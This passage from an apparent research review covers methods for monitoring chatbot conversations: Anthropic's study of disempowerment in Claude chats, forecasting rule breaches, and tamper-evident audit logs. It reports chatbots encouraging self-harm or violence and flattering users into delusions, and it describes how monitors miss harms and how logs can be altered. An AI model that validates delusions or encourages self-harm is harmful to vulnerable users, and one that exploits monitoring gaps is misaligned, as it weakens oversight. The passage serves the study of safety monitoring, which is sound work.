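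The team confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases, according to the paper's main figure, though one passage gives 17%.

Moore and colleagues also compared the scoring model with human raters on a sample of 560 messages. The model agreed with the majority of raters 77.9% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other only moderately well. Two researchers then read every message the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent ones (62%). Much of the difficulty was in telling role-play from sincere statements. Both percentages would probably be lower on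 ordinary traffic, for the same base-rate reasons that apply to OpenAI's distress figures.

Another approach is to keep the user the same and change the chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) uses 56 test conversations of 20 turns each to measure how different models encourage or resist delusional and conspiratorial thinking. It also compares the chat interfaces that ordinary people use with the programming interfaces that researchers usually test. Scripted tests like these can rank models, but they are much shorter than Brooks's conversation.

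The missing comparison group is in the companies' own records. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised data with independent researchers on both confirmed harm and borderline cases, where a user's behaviour looked worrying but no one reported harm. Researchers could then work out how many people receive hours of the kind of praise Brooks did without being harmed.

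## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Adler and Moore and colleagues studied people who had already suffered delusions, so they had no ordinary conversations for comparison. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025, and looked for signs that the chatbot might be distorting what people believed, valued or did. Their study is probably the fullest public attempt so far to measure signs of such influence in everyday chats. Two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote it.

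### Three distortions and four risk factors

Sharma and colleagues consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give them a false idea of how well they would suit other work. It might lead them to value titles and pay over the creative fulfilment they really want. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send it unchanged.

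A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers rated the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That position carries potential for disempowerment even if every decision serves the patient well. Reality distortion potential arises when the AI could distort a user's beliefs. Value judgement distortion potential arises when a user hands moral judgements to the AI, and action distortion potential arises when a user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

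Each measure has four levels. These examples for reality distortion come from the researchers' instructions to the scoring model.

| Level | What the user brings | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fears that headaches mean a brain tumour | Explains that headaches have many causes and recommends a doctor |
| Mild | Asks whether 5G towers caused COVID | Mentions a debate and leaves out the scientific consensus |
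| Moderate | Thinks a neighbour is spying through the television | Calls this quite possible and recommends unplugging it |
| Severe | Wants to invest their life savings using moon phases to predict Bitcoin | Praises the method as a possible genuine edge |

The researchers used the same levels for four "amplifying factors", which they expected to make distortion more likely. Authority projection means treating the AI's judgement as superior to one's own. Attachment is a strong emotional bond with the AI, and reliance means needing it to get through the day. Vulnerability covers signs of distress such as an acute crisis, along with isolation and major upheavals. People can show all four, or ask a chatbot whether to end a marriage, without breaking any usage policy. The study is therefore an example of pre-violation monitoring, although the researchers ran it on stored conversations.

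### How a chat becomes a statistic

The analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, screened out chats with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and chats in which the user had malicious intent. It kept 110,233 conversations (7.35%).
2. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each remaining conversation on all seven measures. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also looked for signs that distortion had occurred, such as regret at having sent a message.
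3. Opus 4.5 wrote a structured summary of the relevant behaviour.
4. Software grouped similar summaries into clusters, and a language model described each cluster with illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

The researchers used Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying chats in bulk, instead of reading the conversations themselves. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe its four layers of privacy protection in *Clio*. The model that summarises each chat is instructed to leave out private information. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. The model that describes the clusters has similar instructions, and a final check removes any cluster whose description still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues audited a run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters.

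These layers depend on the judgement of language models. Clio has no formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. In 2026 Anthropic gave a later set of Clio results to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users and failed, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that this audit settles whether Clio protects privacy, because they extracted medical details from synthetic chats in their own copy of the tool.

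### Rare overall, common in talk about relationships

The approximate rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

| Measure | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
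| Reliance | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations among them.

The rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (the chart in Anthropic's summary shows closer to 9.5%). The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. A company that tracked only the overall rate might see it improve just because more programmers had signed up. A later Anthropic study of people seeking personal guidance, quoted by Willison (2026), found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations overall, but in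 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The two studies used different definitions and samples, so their rates don't form a trend, but relationships had a relatively high rate in both.

Reality distortion came most often from flattering validation and rarely from outright fabrication. In one cluster, users who suspected organised stalking received replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Conversations that distorted beliefs usually escalated, while those where users delegated moral judgements or decisions mostly stayed level. An alarm triggered by rising scores would therefore suit the belief cases better, and could miss someone who steadily asks Claude to make their romantic decisions.

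Anthropic emphasises that users sought these answers and gave up their judgement voluntarily. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), which models how false beliefs build up in chatbot conversations, complicates that account. In the model, users tended to trigger sharper immediate shifts, but the strongest and most persistent influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. A chatbot may sustain a false belief that a user introduced, so a monitor needs to score both sides of the conversation.

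### Signs that distortion had happened

Sharma and colleagues call distortion "actualised" when the transcript suggests that it took place. They found signs of actualised reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and of actualised action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). In the reality cases, people appeared to adopt conspiracy theories and act on them, for instance by ending relationships. In the action cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no actualised value judgement distortion in this sample.

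The researchers regard these rates as a likely lower bound, because someone who regrets taking advice may never return to the chat to mention it. But the rates are a lower bound only if the classifiers produce few false positives, and the researchers tested them on just "a handful of positive examples". Opus 4.5 also has only the transcript, so if a user accuses a relative of stealing and cuts off contact after Claude agrees, the model can't determine whether Claude reinforced a delusion or supported someone who was right.

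Both potential and actualised distortion mostly became more common as the amplifying factors became more severe. Authority projection and attachment had the strongest links with actualised distortion. This makes them plausible warning signs, but the same model rated both the factors and the distortion from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. The scales give "You know better than me" as an example of moderate authority projection and "I only trust your ethical guidance" as an example of severe value judgement distortion potential. A user who talks like this would probably score highly on both, so some of the correlation may come from the wording of the scales.

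### Users liked the risky conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and doing so shares the conversation's text with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

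Approval ratings were below average when there were signs that users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message, a user who has come to believe in a conspiracy doesn't know that something went wrong and thinks Claude helped them discover it. Thumbs-down ratings could therefore help a company find advice that people regret, but would be a poor way to find delusions. Training on such ratings could make the problem worse, as with the GPT-4o update.

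People who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more candid answers. The result for value judgements is especially uncertain because the researchers found no positive examples to check the value-judgement classifier against.

Other research also suggests that people like being agreed with. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites the approval result alongside work by Cheng and colleagues, who found that users trusted and preferred sycophantic chatbots. But it overstates the finding when it describes the risky conversations as "moving" users toward false beliefs or misaligned actions, because Sharma and colleagues measured only the potential for this.

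The researchers also tested whether Anthropic's training would reward disempowering answers. A preference model predicts which answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best reply from larger and larger sets. If the model had favoured disempowering answers, their share among the winners would have risen as the sets grew. The share barely changed, so this preference model did little to encourage or discourage such answers.

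### A rise that nobody can explain

Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the increase continued gradually over several months, which suggests that the new models were not the only cause.

Risky topics also became more common, but rates rose within those topics too, so the change in topics can't explain the whole increase. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, and the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. If better models made fewer coding mistakes, fewer people would have complained about code, and personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the ratings even if they were no more common in ordinary use.

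Ordinary conversations would have provided better evidence, but Anthropic keeps them for only a limited period. If the company had scored a random sample each month and kept the totals, it could have measured the trend without keeping anyone's text.

### How accurate were the ratings?

One person labelled 50 conversations on all seven measures, producing 350 ratings to compare with the model's. Opus 4.5's rating matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and was within one level in 96%. Sharma and colleagues cite the second result in the main text as "over 95%".

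This is a loose standard on a four-level scale. A model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe", so on ordinary traffic it would score above 99% without detecting anything. The test set was harder because the researchers had included extra severe cases. Even so, mistaking a moderate case for a severe one still counts as a success.

That mistake could greatly distort the main results. Moderate reality distortion potential is about five times as common as severe. If Opus 4.5 rated one in ten moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 0.04 percentage points, more than half of the reported 0.076%. Applying the same correction for rare conditions as for OpenAI's distress figures would require error rates at each level, and 50 conversations are too few to estimate them well. Because only one person labelled the conversations,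 we also don't know how often human labellers would agree.

The clusters show that the authority projection classifier, which was meant to find users who put Claude above themselves, also flagged users who made Claude call them "Master". One severe cluster included 15 to 20 cases with phrases such as "Problem solved, my master" in code or in Claude's replies. Authority projection is also the only measure with more severe ratings than moderate ones, perhaps because the classifier reacted to particular words.

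The screening stage would have made the rates too low. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, Haiku 4.5 dropped about 12% of those that Opus 4.5 labeled moderate or severe on at least one measure. If it dropped the same share of conversations with severe reality distortion in the main sample, the corrected rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%. This is a smaller concern than the confusion between moderate and severe. However, the screen kept 22% of the rated conversations and only 7% of the ordinary ones, so it may have dropped a different share of the moderate or severe cases in ordinary traffic.

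The study scored each conversation on its own, a limitation that better classifiers would not fix. The 1,140 severe conversations could have come from 1,140 people or from far fewer who kept coming back. The flags on Adam Raine's chats increased over several months, but this method would have treated each chat as an unrelated case. Someone who becomes dependent through hundreds of short chats might never have a single chat rated above "mild".

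### Checks by outsiders

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it used one Claude model to rate conversations with other Claude models. But the company had little to gain from reporting that users prefer risky conversations, which makes the study more credible. The researchers published their prompts, so other companies can run the same classifiers on their own traffic. *Who's in Charge?* appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, but reviewers could judge only the methods because the chats are private.

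In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The groups could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic, but the company kept the right to review findings for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

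None of the groups tried to replicate the disempowerment study. The Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This is consistent with severe delegation being rare, but it doesn't measure how often delegation leads to harm.

The pilot also revealed weaknesses in the tool. Because no one can read the underlying chats, errors caused by a badly worded question are hard to spot. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions. It also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the instructions slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues took their main rates from separate classifiers that could return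 "none", so this bias would mainly affect their descriptions of what happened in the conversations. They acknowledge that these descriptions weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

### Changing the model or helping one user

Aggregate analysis works well for guiding changes to a model. If the rate of severe reality distortion potential rose from 0.076% to 0.09% between two random samples of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap less than once in 10,000 tries. As with flattery, consistent classifier errors wouldn't hide the change as long as the mix of users stayed much the same. Developers could also use the clusters to decide what to change, for instance by having Claude ask about a user's own values before declaring their partner "toxic".

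Anthropic argues that reducing flattery won't be enough because users also seek out these answers, so it recommends educating users too. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) maps an existing teaching framework onto the study's categories. The framework fits the three distortions better than it fits the emotional side of attachment and reliance. The author acknowledges creating the mapping after reading the study, which makes a good fit easier to find.

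None of this would alert anyone to a particular user in danger. One of the study's clusters describes people in acute suicidal crises who refused to contact a helpline or anyone else, but the description Clio gave the researchers did not identify these people. Anthropic says its ordinary safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Both the safeguards and the research could therefore miss someone whose conversations grow worse over several weeks.

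The anonymity is a policy choice, since Anthropic can also run Clio so that it identifies accounts. For safety investigations, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that the company used this method to find a network of accounts producing material for search-engine optimisation. The coordination between accounts broke the usage policy, although no single conversation did.

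Anthropic could use the same method to look for users in distress, but staff would then see intimate details about people who had broken no rule, and many of the alarms would be false. The anonymous version discards small clusters, so it would miss a new kind of harm until enough people had been affected.

Following users over several weeks could reveal growing dependence without anyone contacting them. But it would make them easier to identify, because a longer history contains more identifying details. Anthropic's privacy assessment relies partly on each study drawing a separate random sample, and the company says it would revisit that assessment if it allowed research that follows the same users over time.

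## Forecasting a violation from the conversation so far

A forecasting monitor runs during a conversation and estimates the chance that somebody will break a rule later in it, whereas Anthropic's classifiers rated conversations that had already ended. Researchers first tried forecasting on arguments between people.

### Predicting quarrels between people

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, collected 1,270 discussions between Wikipedia editors and matched them in pairs. Both discussions in a pair came from the same talk page and began politely, but one ended in a personal attack. The task was to predict which one from only the first comment and the first reply.

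A statistical model that used politeness cues and the type of opening remark correctly picked which of two discussions turned nasty 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding scores from a toxicity classifier raised its accuracy to 64.9%. Human volunteers were right 72% of the time on a sample of 100 pairs. Blunt questions and sentences beginning with "you" were more common at the start of discussions that turned nasty, while greetings and thanks were more common in those that stayed civil.

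Live monitoring is harder because nobody can tell in advance when an attack might come or when the conversation will end. After every comment, the monitor must either raise an alarm or wait. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on this task, using 19,578 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. A discussion counted as derailed if a moderator removed its last comment for being rude or hostile, so the models were predicting whether a user would break a written rule.

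The most accurate model, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma2 9B, was right 71.0% of the time. It caught 76% of the discussions that derailed, on average 3.9 comments before the attack, and wrongly flagged 34% of the others. Half of the test discussions derailed, far more than in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial. If 1% of discussions ended in an attack, the Gemma2 model would raise about 44 false alarms for every true one.

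Many false alarms occur because tense conversations often calm down. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) asked nine volunteers to play the live task as a game, using 84 of the Reddit discussions. By the second round, the volunteers wrongly flagged 15.6% of the calm discussions, compared with 36.2% for the best model. They tended not to flag a discussion when the tension was about to ease. But they also missed more attacks, so their accuracy was similar to the model's.

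Kim and colleagues similarly allow the system to delay an alarm. Whenever it is about to raise one, a language model writes ten possible next replies. If more than seven of them would bring the estimated risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the next real comment.

| Method | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Calm discussions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70.9% | 76.1% | 34.3% |
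| Waits when simulated replies look calm | 70.9% | 68.4% | 26.7% |
| Waits at random | 69.4% | 69.0% | 30.2% |
| Stricter threshold, chosen with hindsight | 70.0% | 66.8% | 26.7% |

The stricter threshold cut false alarms just as much and caught only 1.6 percentage points fewer attacks. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from raising fewer alarms, and a small part from the simulated replies. The comparison is slightly unfair to the simulations because the researchers picked that threshold using the test data.

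Simulated replies also have to be realistic. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) generated five continuations of each discussion and predicted its outcome by majority vote. They report that this raised accuracy on the Wikipedia discussions by 4 to 7 percentage points over earlier methods. But ordinary language models rarely wrote offensive comments because of their safety training, so they first had to fine-tune one on real arguments. A monitor that simulated users with an overly polite model would forecast too few breaches.

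Their paper also measures how much harder forecasting is than detection. A small model classified 95.5% of the Wikipedia discussions correctly when given the whole discussion, including any attack, and 65.4% when given only the civil part.

None of these studies involved a chatbot. A company that runs a chatbot can at least sample the chatbot's possible next replies from the model that would write them.

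### A rule written as a formula

In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) forecast rule violations committed by an AI system rather than a person. They write the rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words for time, such as "always", "next" and "until", to ordinary logic. Engineers use it to check whether software and hardware do things in the right order.

Suppose a company has this rule for its chatbot: after a user reports a crisis, never drop the subject before offering help. The formula needs three statements, each of which is true or false at a given turn. *Crisis* means that the user reports a crisis, *drop* that the chatbot drops the subject, and *help* that it offers help. The rule is then

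□(crisis → (¬drop U help))

The box means "always", the arrow "implies", ¬ "not" and U "until". The formula means that whenever the user reports a crisis, the chatbot must not drop the subject until it offers help. This invented example has the same form as one of the standard patterns that Alamdari and colleagues list.

Checking the rule takes two steps at each turn. First, a labelling function, which can be a language model, uses the conversation to mark each of the three statements true or false. Then ordinary software updates the formula by removing the requirements the chatbot has already met.

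| Turn | What happens | True statements | What the rule now requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks about chemistry homework | None | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The user says they can't go on, and the chatbot says it is sorry | Crisis | Don't drop the subject until help is offered |
| 3 | The user says more, and the chatbot asks a question | None | The same |
| 4 | The chatbot suggests returning to the homework | Drop | The chatbot has broken the rule |

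If the chatbot had given a helpline number at turn 4, it would have met the requirement, and the rule would have applied again to any later crisis.

The software reports that a rule is satisfied, violated or not yet decided. A rule that begins with "always" stays undecided for as long as nobody breaks it, because another crisis could still come. This creates a problem for the example, which has no deadline. A chatbot that discussed the crisis for 200 turns without offering help would never receive the verdict "violated", and neither would one whose user logged off in despair at turn 3. A company could narrow the gap by requiring help in the same turn or the next one:

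□(crisis → (help ∨ ○help))

Here ∨ means "or" and ○ means "at the next turn".

### Testing the checker

A more common way to check a log is to give a language model the whole log and the rules, and ask it to find the breaches. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their own method on logs from AI agents doing three simulated tasks: delivering packages by truck, cooking in a text game, and running school science experiments. The rules concerned order and timing. For instance, one package had to arrive before another, and an agent that picked up an item in the cooking game had to examine it at the next step.

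They ran each method 40 times and scored it on F1, which combines precision (also called positive predictive value) with sensitivity. Their method scored highest in all three tasks. Even when a small model did the labelling, the method matched or beat much larger models used as judges. Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble tracking the order of events as well as recognising them.

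A separate test with random events supports the same conclusion. Smaller models began to make mistakes when two related events were about ten steps apart. Larger models could apply a simple rule over much longer gaps but did worse on a complicated one. The problem could easily arise in a chat where the user mentions a crisis at turn 5 and the chatbot changes the subject at turn 60.

The comparison gives the formulas some advantage. The researchers produced the correct answers by running their own checker on perfect labels, so their method could be marked wrong only because of labelling errors, whereas a judge could also be marked wrong for interpreting the English wording differently. Newer models have also replaced the judges they used, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the gap may now be smaller.

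The method depends heavily on accurate labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a verdict of "violated" is always correct if the labels are perfect. In practice, the language models labelled 98–99% of statements correctly in the science task but only 77–79% in the truck task. A labeller that got 98% of turns right, with independent errors, would have only a 30% chance of labelling a 60-turn conversation without a mistake. One wrong *drop* label after a crisis is enough to produce a false violation. The researchers' variant that resets after each verdict would at least stop that mistake from affecting verdicts on the rest of the conversation.

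Whether a user is in crisis is also much less clear-cut than whether a truck has moved. The formula doesn't help with this problem, which distress classifiers also face.

### Sampling what might come next

To forecast a breach, the monitor generates several possible continuations from the current point, then labels and checks each one. The share that contain a breach is its estimate of the risk. Alamdari and colleagues looked three steps ahead and intervened when the estimate reached a set threshold. They tried three interventions:

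- **Resampling.** The system generates five candidate outputs and uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- **A reminder.** The system adds the rule at risk to the prompt and tells the model to check that it complies.
- **Switching models.** A second copy of the model, with instructions only to follow the rules, chooses the next action.

They tested the three interventions on simplified versions of the trucks and science tasks and on the cooking game, again with 40 runs each. The agents received the rules at every step but sometimes broke them. For every combination of model and task, at least one intervention reduced violations compared with no intervention, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as before. The best intervention varied, so a company would have to find out which one suited its own system. With three interventions, at least one would beat the baseline by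 chance fairly often in any single combination, but chance is a less plausible explanation for a reduction in all of them.

The experiment measured whether violations fell, but not how often the forecasts were right. Accuracy is hard to measure in a live service because once the monitor intervenes, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. A company could instead measure it on stored conversations, by running the monitor on the first part of each one and comparing the forecast with what followed.

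The games were also easier to simulate than a chat. After the first sampled step, the method lets the model continue with no new input. In a chat, the user writes a message before each reply, so the monitor would also have to generate the user's messages, and unrealistic ones could make the forecast worthless.

A company may not need a forecast to enforce the crisis rule, because it could check each reply before sending it and replace any that dropped the subject too early. Forecasting is more useful when an early step makes a later breach hard to avoid, as when a truck is loaded in the wrong order. It would also be useful for breaches by users, since a company can't rewrite what they type.

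### Six breaches in 20 continuations

Suppose a user has reported a crisis and the chatbot hasn't yet offered help. The monitor samples 20 continuations, and the chatbot drops the subject in six of them. The estimated risk is 6/20, or 30%. With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%.

An alert threshold of 20% would trigger an intervention, but one of 50% would not. Both thresholds lie inside the interval, so 20 samples are too few to tell whether the true risk is above or below either one. The table shows how often each threshold would produce an alert if the true risk were known.

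| True risk of a breach | Alert at 20% (at least 4 of 20) | Alert at 50% (at least 10 of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% of the time | Almost never |
| 30% | 89% | 5% |
| 60% | Almost always | 87% |

Of 1,000 conversations with a true risk of 30%, 300 would end in a violation without intervention. The 20% threshold would flag about 893 conversations, including 268 that would end in a violation and 625 that would not. The 50% threshold would flag only about 48, including 14 that would end in a violation. The lower threshold makes sense for a reminder in the prompt, which does little harm when it isn't needed, but not for a call to the police.

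More samples would make the estimate more precise. With 60 breaches in 200 continuations, the interval would narrow to between 24% and 37%, but sampling would take ten times as much computation. The larger sample wouldn't correct for an unrealistic simulated user, because the same bias would affect all 200 continuations.

Sampling even 20 continuations of three turns each requires 60 extra replies for every real one, plus the simulated user messages. A company could avoid generating most of these by sampling only between a report of a crisis and an offer of help, a period the updated formula identifies automatically. The company would then miss the occasional breach that begins and ends within the next three turns.

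The warning would also be short. Three turns may take only a few minutes, and the forum models gave about four comments' notice. That is enough time to change the next reply or switch to a safer model, but too little for a reviewer to read the conversation and contact a relative. In Adam Raine's case, a running count of flags might have given weeks of warning, although it would not have predicted any particular breach.

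### Harms without a rule

This kind of monitor can forecast only breaches of existing written rules. For example, if no rule covers a lonely user's growing dependence on a chatbot, none of the 20 continuations can contain a breach, and the estimated risk is 0% no matter how much the dependence harms the user.

Some rules are also hard to express as a sequence of events. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when ChatGPT was encouraging Allan Brooks's delusions, but flattery is mostly a matter of degree. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that vague descriptions of behaviour are hard to turn into formulas, and that the choice of what to formalise reflects whose interests come first. They also warn that too much confidence in monitoring could lead companies to deploy unsafe systems.

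A company can write a new rule whenever it learns of a new harm. For example, it could require the chatbot to suggest an independent check before endorsing a user's claim to have made a world-changing discovery. Having the monitor apply that rule to everyone would be valuable, but the rule would come too late to warn the people whose cases revealed the harm.

### Watching for drift

Two proposals try to get around this by looking for unusual changes instead of breaches. Neither includes any tests, whereas forum forecasting has been tested on thousands of real conversations and temporal-logic monitoring has been tested in simulated tasks.

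Skumanich and Kim suggest tracking four signals across a whole service: sudden jumps in the volume of output, repeated use of similar text or structure, AI personas that persist across interactions, and similar content spreading between platforms. Human analysts would decide what a pattern meant and document their response. The aim is to observe rather than predict, so analysts would investigate a jump in volume without taking it as a sign that a breach was coming.

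This could reveal a harm that no rule covers, as long as the harm changed one of the four signals. But analysts would need to know how much the signals normally vary, since school exams or a popular new feature could also make the volume of output jump. Skumanich and Kim set no numerical thresholds.

The other proposal is Ruiz, in *Forensic Early-Warning Signals for Behavioural Drift in General-Purpose AI Models*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium platform. It is the work of Jérémy Ruiz, the founder of a company that analyses AI behaviour, and not a Commission document. Ruiz lists five signs that a model may be becoming unstable:

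- Its text, code and reasoning contradict each other.
- It starts interpreting the same prompt differently.
- Its results vary on tasks that should have stable answers.
- Its explanations become shorter or skip steps.
- It gets stuck checking or correcting itself instead of doing the task.

Ruiz gives no data or thresholds, and several of these signs have innocent explanations. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so some variation is normal, and many reasoning models routinely check their own work. In a comment below the post, Ruiz criticises a compliance mechanism because it "only sees what it was designed to see". A list of five signs has the same limitation, even if it covers more than a single rule does.

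The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would make a good first test for both proposals, because the dates are known and OpenAI has admitted that the model's behaviour changed for the worse. The company could calculate the signals for every week of that year and give them to analysts with the dates removed. The results would give the signals some support if the analysts picked out the last week of April and few others, but the signals would be of little use as a warning if the analysts picked out a dozen weeks or missed that one.

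## What an auditor can verify from the logs

The company itself writes and stores the records of running counts, influence scores and forecasts. In an invented example, a company claims "we detect and act on crisis conversations" and lets an independent auditor check. Its chatbot held 1,000,000 conversations in the month under audit. The classifier flagged 2,000 of them, reviewers judged 1,600 of those to be true crises, and the log lists an action for each.

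Its one-sentence claim depends on five others, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Is the log enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the records | A short code that an outsider received at the time | Yes, with that code |
| Nobody left records out | Receipts held by users, or an independent count | No |
| The stated model and classifier produced the replies and scores | The archived software, and the original text to run through it | No |
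| The labels are right | Trained people rereading flagged and unflagged conversations | No, but the auditor can draw the sample from it |
| The action helped the user | Later contact with users, and a comparison group | No |

### An edit in a chain of three records

An auditor needs a record's history as well as its current contents to find out whether anybody altered it. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) is an audit of an AI companion called Lita, whose users could list what it had stored about them. The list showed the current entries but not when they had been written or changed, so a user couldn't have told from the list that an entry was different the day before.

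Hash functions can expose such changes. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || rᵢ)

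Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of text end to end. The last hash therefore depends on every record and their order. The example below uses invented hashes, shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original content | Original hash | Hash after an edit to r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 02:17, score 0.62, no action | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| r₂ | 02:31, score 0.91, no action | 5d07 | b3a4 |
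| r₃ | 02:40, score 0.34, no action | e29a | 1f68 |

The score at 02:31 is above the threshold of 0.80, and the company does nothing. Months later, an employee changes "no action" in r₂ to "helpline shown". If the employee changes nothing else, r₂ no longer matches its stored hash, 5d07. Replacing 5d07 with b3a4 moves the mismatch to r₃, whose stored hash, e29a, depends on 5d07. To hide the edit, the employee has to recalculate every hash from r₂ to the end of the log.

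*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a small working version. It stores events in a text file and chains them with a standard hash function, SHA-256, starting from the fixed word "GENESIS". A checking program recalculates the chain and reports the position of the first mismatch. The program would catch the careless edit at r₂, but it would find nothing wrong if the employee had recalculated all the later hashes. It would also accept a file from which someone had cut the last 100 records.

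### The hash that somebody else keeps

The careful edit fails if an outsider, such as the auditor, a regulator or a time-stamping service, already holds the original final hash, e29a. The company cannot produce a chain that contains the altered record and still ends in e29a. The outsider cannot read the chats from the hash.

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes how to prove when a document existed without showing it to anyone. In one version, a time-stamping service chains together the hashes that all its clients submit, so back-dating one document would mean changing hashes that other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta argue that this makes back-dating infeasible even if the service colludes. A time-stamp of this kind could settle whether the scores on the 377 flagged messages in the Raine case existed while Raine was alive or came from a later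 run of the software.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for an untrusted operator. They consider it impractical to stop such an operator from altering or destroying records in its own custody, so they aim to ensure that tampering is detected. This requires frequent audits, because the operator can safely change any record it knows nobody will audit.

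The company also has to submit its hashes often. If it submits one only once a day, it can rewrite that day's records until it sends the hash. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour of a teenager's worrying prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. To test a target like that, an auditor would want a new hash every few minutes.

A dishonest company could keep two versions of its log and give a different final hash to each outsider. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling acknowledge this weakness in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, their specification for public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but leave the remedy to others. Crosby and Wallach suggest that outsiders compare the hashes they have received, or that the operator publish each hash where everyone can see it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026)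 proposes a blockchain for this purpose, though its logs are of AI agents that use tools.

### Checking one conversation without seeing the rest

Proving that one conversation belongs to a simple hash chain means working through all the later records, which is slow and could expose other people's chats. A Merkle tree avoids both problems. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. The company gives the root to the outsider.

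Laurie and colleagues give an example with seven records, d0 to d6:

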